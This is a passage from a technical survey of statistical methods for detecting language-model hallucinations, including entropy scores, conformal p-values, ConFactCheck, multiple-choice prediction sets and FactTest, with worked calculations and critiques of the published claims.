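The average entropy reflects uncertainty across the whole answer, while the maximum reflects only the most uncertain token. Suppose an answer has five tokens with entropies of 0.05, 0.10, 0.02, 1.40 and 0.08. The average is 0.33 and the maximum is 1.40. If 80 per cent of the pooled sound tokens have an entropy of 0.33 or less, and 97 per cent have 1.40 or less, the score is √(0.80 × 0.97), or 0.88.

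### What the two theorems promise

Both theorems assume that the token entropies of a sound answer are independent draws from one distribution shared by all sound answers.

The first theorem extends the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to answers of varying length and bounds the error in the estimated reference curve, F0. With L sound answers, the probability that the estimate is off by ε or more anywhere is at most 2 exp(−2Lε²). For 95 per cent confidence that the error stays below 0.05, 738 sound answers are enough. If every answer has at least ten tokens, 74 are enough, because each token counts as separate evidence under the theorem.

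A small error in the F0 curve can cause a larger error in the score. Villani and colleagues show that an error of ε in F0 can change the score by up to √(2ε), so an error of 0.05 can change it by up to 0.32. The limit is lower when both F0 values are well above zero.

The second theorem says that false alarms and missed hallucinations both become exponentially rarer as answers get longer, provided that hallucinated tokens have a higher average entropy and a higher maximum possible entropy than sound ones. For a cut-off that corresponds to an average entropy of μ, the false-alarm rate is at most

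exp[−2m(μ − μ0)² / (log d)²],

where m is the number of tokens in the answer, μ0 is the average entropy of sound tokens and d is the size of the vocabulary.

For short answers this limit is too loose to be useful. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a generous gap of 0.5 between μ and μ0, it allows a false-alarm rate of up to 95 per cent for a ten-token answer. The limit falls to 5 per cent only when the answer has 645 tokens. If the tester computes entropies from only the 20 most probable tokens, 54 tokens are enough, but the answers in the experiments typically had between 4 and 15.

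Villani and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial answers made by drawing tokens at random from the pools of sound and hallucinated tokens. Error rates were around 30 to 40 per cent for answers of ten tokens and below 0.1 per cent for answers of 1,000. These results confirm the arithmetic, but they cannot test the assumption that tokens are independent, because drawing them at random makes them so.

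They tested that assumption separately by measuring how strongly each token's entropy correlates with the next one's in 18,705 real answers. The median correlation was only 0.061, and 80.5 per cent of answers were within the range expected by chance. But for a ten-token answer that range extends to about ±0.62, so the check can miss strong dependence. It also measures correlation only within each answer. If some questions make a model uncertain throughout its answer even when it is correct, correct answers do not share one distribution, and correlations between neighbouring tokens may not reveal this.

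### Why the score is not a p-value

Although the score lies between 0 and 1 and comes from a cumulative distribution, 1 − CES is not a p-value for answers longer than one token, because F0 describes single tokens and the score applies it to the average and the maximum of many. For a one-token answer, 1 − CES is a p-value if F0 is continuous and accurate.

The maximum of a long answer is usually high. If m sound tokens are independent, the probability that all of them stay below x is F0(x) to the power m. The p-value of the maximum is therefore

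p = 1 − F0(maximum)^m.

Suppose the most uncertain token in a 50-token answer has an F0 value of 0.99, so that only 1 per cent of sound tokens are more uncertain. The p-value is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 0.39, which means that about 39 per cent of sound answers of that length contain a token at least as uncertain. For the p-value to be 0.05, that token would need an F0 value of about 0.999.

The average has the opposite problem. Averaging 50 tokens evens out their differences, so the result rarely strays far from μ0, and even a modest F0 value can be unusual. Suppose, for illustration, that the entropies of sound tokens follow an exponential distribution:

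| Part of the score, 50 tokens | F0 value | 1 − F0 | Actual p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Average entropy | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

This answer scores 0.84, which does not show that one part is ordinary and the other is at the edge of significance. The meaning of a score also changes with the answer's length. Under the same assumption, a typical sound answer scores 0.50 if it has one token and about 0.79 if it has 50. Scores therefore cannot be comparable across tasks that call for answers of very different lengths unless the cut-off is reset, although Villani and colleagues say they are comparable across models and tasks without doing so.

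A tester who assumes independence could get a p-value by simulation. They would draw m tokens from F0 thousands of times, compute the score each time, and find the fraction of scores at least as high as the observed one.

The result would depend heavily on the assumption that tokens are independent. If the most uncertain 1 per cent of sound tokens occurred in clusters of five, only about 10 per cent of 50-token sound answers would contain any, compared with 39 per cent under independence. Clustering also makes high averages more common than in the simulation, so a test based on the average would raise too many false alarms.

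### Ranking the score among sound answers

The conformal p-value avoids these difficulties. The tester divides the sound answers into two groups, builds F0 from the first, and computes the score of every answer in the second. The p-value of a new answer comes from the rank of its score among those of the second group, as before.

Each item in the calibration set is a whole answer, regardless of how many tokens it contains. The proof assumes only that the scores of whole answers are exchangeable, so tokens within an answer can depend on one another in any way, and F0 need not be accurate.

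The two groups need to be separate because the score must not depend on the calibration answers. A set of 500 answers is large enough to split. If 27 per cent are hallucinated, 365 are sound, and using 165 of those for F0 and the other 200 for ranking allows p-values as small as 1/201.

Villani and colleagues instead suggest using held-out labelled answers to choose a cut-off that keeps the observed false-alarm rate at or below alpha. This is close to conformal ranking but lacks its guarantee. With 20 sound answers and alpha at 0.10, the tester can allow two false alarms, and so could set the cut-off at the third-highest score. A new sound answer would exceed that cut-off with probability 3/21, or 14 per cent.

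Even with ranking, long answers could have more false alarms than short ones, because the guarantee applies to the mixture of lengths in the calibration set as a whole. One solution is to rank each answer only among answers of similar length. *GridAnchor* (2026), which describes a system for detecting hallucinations in the automated control of energy networks, similarly groups claims by type and computes conformal p-values within each group. It uses six classes, such as claims about voltage or storage, because their scores have different distributions. The false-alarm limit then holds within each class, but each class needs its own calibration set.

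### Results on 80 pairs of model and dataset

Villani and colleagues tested ten models (six open and four from OpenAI) on eight datasets of questions and mathematics problems. Each of the 80 experiments used up to 500 questions, and another language model judged which answers were wrong. Typically, 27 per cent of answers were hallucinated.

In each experiment, they first pooled the tokens of all sound answers and, separately, those of all hallucinated answers, then compared the two pools with a KS test. The difference was significant at the 0.05 level in 72 of the 80 experiments. The median KS distance was 0.100, and the pools' averages typically differed by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

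After Villani and colleagues subtracted each pool's average from its entropies, all 80 differences were significant. They conclude that the shape of the distribution carries information beyond the average. The test rules out a pure shift, but a pure shift was always unlikely because entropy cannot fall below zero and confident tokens have entropies close to zero in both pools. Subtracting different averages moves these tokens apart, so the subtraction itself creates a gap between the pools.

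For detecting individual hallucinated answers, the median AUROC of the Calibrated Entropy Score was 0.653, with results ranging from 0.50 to 0.79.

| Method | Answers needed | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding regression | 10 | 0.665 |
| Calibrated Entropy Score | 1 | 0.653 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.652 |
| Kernel language entropy (three versions) | 10 | 0.647–0.651 |
| Length of the answer | 1 | 0.562 |
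| KS test against F0 | 1 | 0.555 |

Among 17 methods ranked in every experiment, the score had an average rank of 6.29, and the best method, a version of kernel language entropy that needs ten samples, had 6.16. The difference is far too small to be significant. But perplexity, which also needs only one answer, had an average rank of 8.20 and was not significantly different from the best method by the same test. The results therefore support using a single answer more than they support this particular formula.

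Another method asks the model whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability of a positive reply as the score. It takes little compute, and for some models it did better than the Calibrated Entropy Score. For GPT-4o-mini, it did better on seven of the eight datasets, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.70 on the biomedical questions. For most of the open models, it did little better than guessing.

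An AUROC of 0.65 is low for a detector. If the scores of sound and hallucinated answers followed normal distributions with equal spread, a test with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate would catch only about 23 per cent of hallucinations. Li and colleagues reported far higher figures, but these are not directly comparable. They counted a prompt as sound only if nearly all of its 20 answers passed, so they labelled most prompts with varied answers as hallucinated, which favours scores based on disagreement. Their best single score had an AUROC of 0.95 with a Mistral-7B model on TriviaQA, whereas Villani and colleagues, who labelled individual answers, obtained 0.75 with semantic entropy.

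Villani and colleagues used the same answers to build F0 and to evaluate the score, and they describe the AUROCs as in-sample results. They also compared 44 ways of combining entropy statistics on the same 80 experiments. The published formula performed best, so part of its tiny lead over perplexity may come from this selection.

Reusing the data probably did little to inflate the AUROC, because F0 mainly rescales the entropies. The median AUROC was the same when F0 was built from all answers, including hallucinated ones, and when hallucinated tokens made up half the reference pool. Villani and colleagues present this as robustness to bad labels and attribute it to the large overlap between the two distributions. That overlap also makes the score poor at detecting hallucinations.

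Labeling errors matter more for a p-value because hallucinated answers wrongly included in the calibration set tend to have high scores, which raises the p-values of new answers and lowers the test's power. The experiments report no false-alarm rate on new answers at a cut-off fixed in advance, so they do not test whether that rate would stay at or below a chosen alpha.

### Clear differences between pools, weak detection of answers

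A difference can be significant in 72 of 80 experiments and still be of little use for judging one answer, because significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference. Suppose 500 answers have ten tokens each and 27 per cent of the tokens come from hallucinated answers. The KS test then compares 3,650 tokens with 1,350, and any distance above about 0.043 is significant at the 0.05 level, which is less than half the median distance of 0.100.

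A ten-token answer provides only ten observations, so its KS distance from F0 must reach about 0.41 to be statistically significant. A true distance of 0.100 would be significant only at around 180 tokens.

The KS distance also limits a test that flags single tokens whose entropy is above a cut-off. The share of hallucinated tokens flagged can exceed the share of sound tokens flagged by at most the KS distance. With a distance of 0.100, a cut-off that flags 10 per cent of sound tokens flags at most 20 per cent of hallucinated ones. Combining the tokens of an answer helps only to the extent that each one adds new evidence.

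Many tokens provide little evidence of hallucination. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied answers in which annotators had marked the exact hallucinated passages. Entropy distinguished the first token of a hallucinated passage from sound tokens with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but for later tokens the AUROC was barely above 0.5. Once a model has written the first piece of a wrong name, the rest follows almost automatically, so its entropy is low.

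The passages had a median length of six to eight tokens. If the first of seven tokens has an AUROC of 0.80 and the other six have 0.52, the pooled AUROC is 0.56. A long answer with one invented date also has far more sound tokens than hallucinated ones, whereas the second theorem assumes that every token of a hallucinated answer comes from the hallucinated distribution. Longer answers may therefore be no easier to judge, contrary to the theorem's prediction.

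These findings support including the maximum in the score, since it can pick out the first wrong token. But in a longer answer, correct tokens have more chances to produce a high maximum. Snel and Oh also found that the first wrong token was much easier to detect in some answers than in others.

### ConFactCheck reverses the null hypothesis

Token probabilities and a KS test also appear in ConFactCheck, a method that Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, propose for checking individual facts. It starts from one answer but then asks further questions. In their example, a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. ConFactCheck

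1. extracts key facts from the sentence, such as the country and the years;
2. generates a question for each fact, such as when Argentina won;
3. has a language model answer each question;
4. flags the fact if the new answer does not match it, as happens here when the model replies 1978, 1986 and 2022;
5. applies a KS test to the facts that do match.

In its last step, ConFactCheck examines the five most probable tokens for the new answer. One token should have most of the probability if the model is confident, while all five should have similar probabilities if it is unsure. The null hypothesis is that the distribution is uniform. ConFactCheck accepts the fact if the p-value is below 0.05 and otherwise labels it hallucinated.

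A small p-value thus counts in favour of the fact, whereas in the tests described so far it counts against the output. The significance level, alpha = 0.05, limits the chance of rejecting uniformity when the distribution is uniform. It would limit missed hallucinations only if every hallucinated fact had a uniform distribution. When a model confidently repeats a false belief, the distribution is very uneven, so ConFactCheck accepts the fact however small alpha is.

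The 0.05 threshold does not limit false alarms either. A false alarm occurs when the test fails to reject uniformity for a sound fact, and how often that happens depends on the test's power, which alpha alone does not determine. The test uses only five numbers, so its power is likely to be low. Lowering alpha to 0.01 would make rejection harder, so ConFactCheck would flag more facts and raise more false alarms. The method also treats a failure to reject as evidence of uniformity, the mistake that Magesh and colleagues warned about.

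The p-value has a more basic problem, because a KS test requires independent observations and five probabilities that add up to 1 are not independent. Gupta and colleagues do not explain how they turn these numbers into a sample. If the test treats them as five draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, five equal probabilities of 0.2 give a KS distance of 0.8 and a p-value of 0.0006. The test would then classify the model as confident when its uncertainty is greatest.

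Another possibility is to add up the token probabilities from most to least likely and compare the running totals with those of a flat distribution. Five equal probabilities then give a distance of 0, as intended. If the test counts these as five observations, it accepts a fact when the top token has at least about 76 per cent of the probability, or the top two have at least 96 per cent. The significance level would then indirectly set a confidence cut-off and have no connection to the rate of either error.

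The step can still be useful as a rule of thumb. Gupta and colleagues measured its effect with the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes how many of the flagged items are hallucinated as the cut-off varies. Random flagging gives an area equal to the share of hallucinated items in the data, and perfect detection gives an area of 1.

| Model | Dataset | Matching only | With the KS step | Relative gain |
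|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Open | 0.66 | 0.73 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 0.79 | 0.83 | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WebQA | 0.56 | 0.66 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NQ-Open | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.82 | 0.84 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WebQA | 0.68 | 0.71 | 5% |

The step improved every result, though only slightly for Qwen. The comparison omits a plain cut-off on the top token's probability, which might have worked as well, and does not measure either error rate at the 0.05 level. To control false alarms, a tester could run facts known to be sound through the same questions and rank each new fact's top-token probability among theirs.

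## Testing each candidate answer to a multiple-choice question

A multiple-choice question lists every possible answer, so a tester can run a separate test on each option. The null hypothesis in each test is that the option is the correct answer. The tester rejects options whose scores would be unusual for a correct answer and keeps the rest, which may leave one option, several or none.

Ye (2025), in *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control*, applies this approach to language models. The calibration set consists of questions with known answers. For each question, the tester records the score of the true option, whether or not the model chose it. This requires only an answer key, so nobody has to label the model's outputs as sound or hallucinated.

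### From 20 samples to four p-values

Ye asks the model each question 20 times and limits each reply to a single token. The non-conformity score of an option is

s = 1 − (number of samples that chose the option) / 20.

An option that the model chose 12 times therefore scores 0.40, and one that it never chose scores 1. An option's p-value comes from ranking its score among the scores of the correct options in the calibration set.

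Suppose the true options for 19 calibration questions have these invented scores: 0 (four times), 0.05, 0.10 (twice), 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 1. On a new question, the model's 20 samples are split among three of the four options.

| Option | Samples | Score | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.40 | 8 | 9/20 = 0.45 |
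| B | 6 | 0.70 | 4 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| C | 2 | 0.90 | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 |
| D | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 |

With alpha at 0.10, the tester rejects D and keeps A, B and C. Raising alpha to 0.20 leaves A and B, raising it to 0.25 leaves only A, and raising it to 0.45 leaves none.

The tester runs four tests but does not need the kind of multiple-testing correction that Li and colleagues use. Only one option is correct, so only one of the four null hypotheses is true, and the tester can wrongly reject at most one.

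### Prediction sets and coverage

The surviving options form a conformal prediction set. Testers usually build this set without computing p-values. They sort the n calibration scores, find the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and keep every option that scores at or below it. In the example, k is 18 when α is 0.10. The 18th smallest score is 0.90, so the set is again A, B and C.

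*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that the two procedures always exclude the same options. An option falls outside the cut-off exactly when at least (n + 1)(1 − α) of the n calibration scores are lower than the option's score. That leaves at most α(n + 1) − 1 calibration scores that are at least as large. Adding 1 to this count and dividing by n + 1 gives a p-value of at most α, so the test rejects the option too.

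Coverage is the probability that a question's set contains the true answer. If the new question and the calibration questions are exchangeable, coverage is at least 1 − α. This bound applies to the average over easy and hard questions, so coverage can be below 1 − α on the hard ones.

### Ties can make the test reject the true answer

Ye's formula for the p-value counts only the calibration scores that are strictly larger than the option's score. This matters only when scores tie, which is common because 20 samples allow only 21 possible scores. In the example, Ye's formula gives option C a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10, because it excludes the calibration score of exactly 0.90. With alpha at 0.10, the test rejects C, although C is in the conformal prediction set.

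Ye's proof that the strict formula and the conformal set are equivalent assumes that if an option's score is at or below the cut-off (the k-th smallest calibration score), then fewer than k calibration scores are at or below the option's score. This is false when the option's score equals the cut-off, as C's does.

The strict formula does the most damage when the model is perfect. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in all 20 samples on all 19 calibration questions and on the new question. Every correct option scores 0. Since no calibration score is strictly larger than 0, the strict formula gives the correct option a p-value of 1/20. With alpha at 0.05, the test rejects the correct answer to every question. Counting ties raises that p-value to 20/20, while the wrong options still have p-values of 1/20, so the set contains only the correct answer.

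Weak models can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a model never samples the true answer on 15 per cent of questions. Those true answers have the maximum score of 1, so the strict formula gives them the smallest possible p-value. With alpha at 0.10 and at least nine calibration questions, the test rejects all of them, and the error rate is at least 15 per cent. If the tester counts ties, those true answers have a p-value of about 0.15 and the test keeps them, but it also keeps every other option that the model never sampled. The resulting set is valid but useless because it contains all the options.

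Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, obtained such sets with 16 samples per question and a formula that counts ties. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, the median set for a small Llama model contained all ten options at an alpha of 0.10. Their full system, which passes uncertain questions to a larger model, never excluded the true answer at that level, but excluded it on 19.4 per cent of questions at an alpha of 0.20. Dou and colleagues explain that ties can push the error rate well below alpha, because the cut-off can move only in steps of 1/16.

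Drawing more samples would make the steps smaller, but the number needed rises quickly. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, calculate that estimating an answer's probability to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, takes 9,604 samples. They instead separate tied answers by adding two terms to the score. One measures how widely the samples for the question are spread, and the other measures how similar an answer is in meaning to the most frequent answer. On trivia questions with a target error rate of 25 per cent, their sets contained 1.43 answers on average, compared with 1.59 for a standard method that uses the model's probabilities directly.

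Another solution is to break ties at random. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of conformal prediction that does this and has an error rate of exactly alpha. The drawback is that the same samples can produce different sets on different runs.

### Similar error rates, very different sets

Ye tested the method on MMLU, which has four options per question and covers 57 subjects, and on MMLU-Pro. Within each subject, Ye used half the questions for calibration and half for testing, then averaged the results over 100 random splits. The error rate is the share of questions whose set lacks the true answer.

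| Dataset | Model | Error rate, alpha = 0.1 | Average set size, alpha = 0.1 | Average set size, alpha = 0.4 | Average set size, alpha = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.088 | 1.98 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| MMLU | Llama-3-8B | 0.091 | 2.07 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.090 | 1.98 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| MMLU | Vicuna-7B | 0.091 | 2.94 | 1.50 | 0.55 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.099 | 6.00 | 2.44 | 0.78 |
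| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3-8B | 0.097 | 6.78 | 2.78 | 0.79 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.097 | 6.58 | 2.40 | 0.64 |
| MMLU-Pro | Vicuna-7B | 0.098 | 7.86 | 4.43 | 1.62 |

Vicuna-7B is the weakest of these models, yet its error rates are almost the same as the others'. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) points out that if there are no ties, the true answer's p-value has the same distribution whatever the data. An error rate close to alpha therefore does not indicate how much a model knows.

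The size of the sets shows how much the scores contribute. Keeping each option at random with probability 0.9 would also retain the true answer 90 per cent of the time, but the sets would contain 3.6 of the four options on average. At an alpha of 0.1 on MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B's sets contain an average of 1.98 options, made up of 0.91 true answers and 1.07 of the three wrong options. The test's power to reject a wrong option is therefore about 64 per cent, compared with about 32 per cent for Vicuna-7B and 10 per cent for the random rule.

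The error rates follow alpha so closely that the scores probably had few ties. Suppose the true option received all 20 samples on 30 per cent of questions. At an alpha of 0.8, with a reasonably large calibration set, the strict formula would reject every true answer, while a formula that counts ties would reject at most 70 per cent. Ye reports an error rate of 78.5 per cent at that alpha for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, which matches neither result. Ye's experiments therefore give little evidence about how the strict formula performs when ties are common.

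### Why sets can contain less than one option on average

An average set size below one means some sets are empty. When the model's samples are split among the options, the cut-off determines whether the set contains several options or none. With four options and 20 samples, the most frequent option gets at least five samples, so it scores at most 0.75. A cut-off of 0.75 or more therefore never produces an empty set. If the cut-off is below 0.50, an option needs more than half the samples to survive, so no set can contain two options. Raising alpha lowers the cut-off, which turns sets with several options into empty ones.

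At an alpha of 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B's sets on MMLU contain 0.34 options on average. If no set contains more than one option, about 34 of every 100 questions have a one-option set and 66 have an empty set. The reported error rate is 68.4 per cent, so about 32 of the 34 one-option sets, or 93 per cent, contain the true answer. Nearly all the errors are then empty sets, which a user can see and disregard.

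Ye recommends an alpha of about 0.4 because the average set size is then close to one. This is poor advice for a user who wants a single trustworthy answer. At that level, the sets for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU leave out the true answer on 39 per cent of questions, and an average near one can come from a mix of empty sets and sets with two or more options. On MMLU-Pro, the average set size at the same alpha ranges from 2.4 to 4.4.

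### Does belonging to the set make an answer right?

Nie, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *FACTTEST*, call it "fundamentally flawed" to control hallucinations by accepting the model's answer whenever it belongs to the prediction set. Coverage requires the set to contain the true answer most of the time, but the set can also contain any number of wrong answers. In their extreme case, a set with guaranteed 100 per cent coverage must include every possible answer, so a tester would accept every hallucination.

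The objection is even stronger when the score is based on frequency. If the model's final answer is the option it samples most often, that option has the lowest score and belongs to every non-empty set. Checking whether it is in the set only shows whether the set is empty, and empty sets are rare at low alpha. For this reason, Nie and colleagues reverse the null hypothesis to presume that the answer is wrong, so that alpha limits the share of wrong answers the test accepts.

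They also tried prediction sets with two possible labels for the model's answer, "correct" and "incorrect". The system answered a question only if the set excluded "incorrect". With standard conformal calibration, the system often refused every question, because the sets had to cover both labels at once.

The size of the set is more useful than whether it contains a given answer. A one-option set can be wrong only if the test rejected the true answer, which happens with probability at most alpha, so the share of all questions with a wrong one-option set is also at most alpha. Dou and colleagues use this to decide when a small model may answer by itself. If its set contains one option, the system gives that answer, and otherwise it passes the question to a larger model. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) also treats a one-option set as often the most desirable outcome and presents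 a score designed to produce more of them.

The limit applies to the error rate across all questions, so the error rate among one-option sets can be much higher than alpha. In experiments by Dou and colleagues with alpha at 0.10, the small Llama model produced one-option sets for 95.6 per cent of questions on a reading test, so at most about 10 per cent of those answers could be wrong under the guarantee. On MMLU, it produced them for only 31.3 per cent of questions, so up to 32 per cent of those answers could be wrong under the same guarantee.

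Empty sets lower this limit because each one is an error and counts towards alpha. If 4 per cent of sets are empty and 50 per cent contain one option, then with alpha at 0.10 at most 6 per cent of all questions can have a wrong one-option set. That is 12 per cent of the one-option sets, compared with 20 per cent if no sets were empty. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) reports an example from a two-label breast cancer dataset. Almost 19 per cent of the sets were empty, none contained both labels, and very few of the one-label sets were wrong.

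A tester can also report how the set changes with alpha instead of choosing one level. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues define the credibility of a prediction as the smallest alpha at which the set is empty, which equals the largest p-value. The prediction's confidence is one minus the smallest alpha that leaves a single option. In the worked example, A has a credibility of 0.45 and a confidence of 0.75. If the samples had been split evenly among the four options, every option would have a score of 0.75 and a p-value of 0.20, so the credibility would be 0.20 and no alpha would leave a single option.

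## Presuming the answer wrong until the test accepts it

Suppose nurses at a hospital ask a chatbot about drug doses. If the system withholds a correct dose, the nurse looks it up elsewhere, but if it passes on a wrong one, a patient may be poisoned. Nie and colleagues name incorrect diagnoses and uncertain legal advice as the errors they most want to prevent. Their method, FactTest, therefore presumes that an answer is wrong. Alpha then caps the missed-hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the test accepts.

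A test whose null hypothesis is that the answer is correct cannot give the hospital this assurance, because its alpha limits only how many correct doses it flags. The choice of null hypothesis matters most when the score cannot distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. With alpha at 0.05, the test then accepts about 95 per cent of wrong answers, compared with about 5 per cent if the null hypothesis is that the answer is wrong. The second test also rejects about 95 per cent of correct answers, but that is safer than accepting most wrong ones when a wrong answer can kill someone.

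Statisticians call this approach Neyman–Pearson classification. It caps the probability of the worse of two errors, then makes the other as rare as possible. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, use cancer diagnosis as their example. Telling a cancer patient that they are healthy can be fatal, while the opposite mistake causes anxiety and further tests. An alternative is to weight each error by its severity and minimize the weighted total. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, argue that a cap is more natural when people cannot agree on the weights or find it morally unacceptable to assign them.

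Neither presumption is mathematically preferable. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* shows that two clinical tasks, finding high-risk patients to treat and finding low-risk patients to spare from unnecessary procedures, are the same problem with the labels swapped.

However, a cap on missed hallucinations is easy to meet. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system that abstains on every input never hallucinates. A useful test must also accept a reasonable share of the correct answers.

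### Setting the cut-off from wrong answers

FactTest uses a certainty score, so in this section a higher score means a less suspect answer. The score can be the negative of any entropy described earlier. To set the cut-off, the tester

1. asks the model a set of questions with known answers;
2. keeps only the n wrong answers and computes the certainty score of each;
3. sorts these scores from lowest to highest;
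4. uses the k-th lowest as the cut-off, with k chosen by the formula below;
5. accepts a new answer only if its score is above the cut-off.

The formula is

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j), summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The tester picks the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, the accepted chance of drawing an unlucky calibration set.

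To derive the formula, let q be the certainty score that a fraction α of all the model's wrong answers exceed, and assume no ties. The test accepts more than a fraction α of wrong answers only if its cut-off is below q. Since the cut-off is the k-th lowest calibration score, this happens only if at least k of the n calibration scores are below q. Each score is below q with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so the number of scores below q follows a binomial distribution, and v(k) is the probability that this number is at least k.

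With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, the test accepts at most a share α of wrong answers. This is the stronger kind of guarantee, which covers the particular calibration set in use. It holds for any model and any score, as long as the new wrong answers come from the same distribution as the calibration ones. (Nie and colleagues also propose a correction for when they do not.)

The binomial formula builds in a margin, which shrinks as the calibration set grows. A simpler rule would leave out the margin and set the cut-off so that exactly 5 per cent of the wrong calibration answers score above it. When Tong, Feng and Li tried the equivalent rule on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 points each, the true error rate was below 5 per cent in only about half of them.

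### Why the test needs at least 59 wrong answers

The strictest cut-off that the calibration data can supply is the highest score of any wrong answer. It is too low only if all n wrong answers score below q, which has probability (1 − α)^n. If even this exceeds δ, no calibration score is a safe cut-off. The tester therefore needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

With α and δ both at 0.05, the test needs at least 59 wrong answers before it can accept any answer, because the probability is 0.051 with 58 (0.95^58) and 0.048 with 59. With exactly 59, it accepts an answer only if the model is more certain of it than of any of the wrong ones.

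| Wrong calibration answers | Number allowed above the cut-off | Share above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 58 or fewer | The test refuses everything | – |
| 59 | 0 | 0% |
| 93 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 124 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |

Raising α to 0.10 lowers the minimum to 29, and raising δ to 0.10 instead lowers it to 45. Tong, Feng and Li swap these two figures by mistake. An α of 0.01 with δ at 0.05 requires 299.

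The FactTest abstract states that the method "works for any number of human-annotated samples". The guarantee does always hold, but when the samples include too few wrong answers, it holds because the cut-off is infinite and the test accepts nothing.

The minimum is 59 wrong answers, so a more accurate model has to answer more questions to reach it. A model that is wrong 63 per cent of the time needs about 93 questions. One that is wrong 5 per cent of the time needs about 1,180, and someone has to check every answer.

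Medicine has the same difficulty with rare diseases. Tong, Xia and colleagues describe a lung cancer dataset in which only 31 of 181 patients have mesothelioma. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the rate of missed mesothelioma is at most 5 per cent would need almost twice that many cases just to set the cut-off. Tong, Xia and colleagues avoid this minimum by assuming that the measurements follow normal distributions. That assumption would be hard to defend for hallucination scores, since many answers can have an entropy of exactly zero.

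### The same test as a conformal p-value

FactTest never computes a p-value, but Nie and colleagues show that it makes the same decisions as a conformal test calibrated on wrong answers. That test ranks a new answer's certainty among those of the n wrong answers, so a small p-value counts in favour of the answer. FactTest accepts an answer exactly when its p-value is at or below (n − k + 1)/(n + 1). This limit is 1/60, or 0.017, with 59 wrong answers and 39/1,001, or 0.039, with 1,000. These limits are stricter than alpha, here 0.05, because FactTest needs its guarantee to cover the particular calibration set used. If a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets were enough, the p-value could be compared with 0.05 itself, and the test could start accepting answers with only 19 wrong answers.

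The components are older than FactTest. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* described calibrating within a single class for problems such as spam filtering, where one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other.

Nie and colleagues also ran the version with the average guarantee. On FEVER, one of their four datasets, that version's missed-hallucination rate was about one percentage point higher than FactTest's, and its accepted answers were one or two points less accurate.

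### When the test refuses few correct answers

If somebody knew the true probability that each answer is correct, the best possible test would accept every answer whose probability exceeds some cut-off. No other test with the same cap on missed hallucinations would accept more correct answers. Nie and colleagues prove a bound on how many more correct answers FactTest refuses than this ideal test does. The gap is small when

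- the score ranks answers in nearly the same order as their true probabilities of being correct;
- the calibration set contains many wrong answers;
- few wrong answers lie close to the ideal cut-off, where a small error in the score would change the decision.

The theorem compares FactTest only with the ideal test, which may refuse most correct answers if right and wrong answers look alike. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (2025) derives a related trade-off for systems that limit errors among the questions they answer. Such a system has to abstain more often when the evidence reveals less about correctness.

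The theorem also assumes a continuous score, but a score based on counting a few samples is discrete. Five sampled answers can agree in only seven patterns (all five the same, four and one, and so on), so their entropy has seven possible values and the cut-off can move only in large steps. With this score, raising alpha from 0.05 to 0.10 did not change the accuracy on accepted answers for any of the 12 pairs of model and dataset.

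### Accuracy on the accepted answers

The main experiments used LLaMA and OpenLLaMA, open models from 2023 with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on four datasets. ParaRel (5,584 test questions) tests knowledge of single facts. HotpotQA (7,405) requires combining information from several documents, which the model receives with the question. In WiCE (958) and FEVER (9,999), the model chooses one of three verdicts on whether evidence supports a claim.

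The model gave its answer at temperature zero. Nie and colleagues then sampled 5, 10 or 15 more answers at temperature 0.7 to compute the score. They used plain entropy, which counts identical answers, semantic entropy, and kernel language entropy.

They compared FactTest with the unfiltered model and with SelfCheckGPT, the method by Manakul and colleagues, which here accepted an answer if its contradiction score against five samples was below 0.5. The results for OpenLLaMA-3B, with alpha at 0.05 and 15 samples for FactTest, were as follows:

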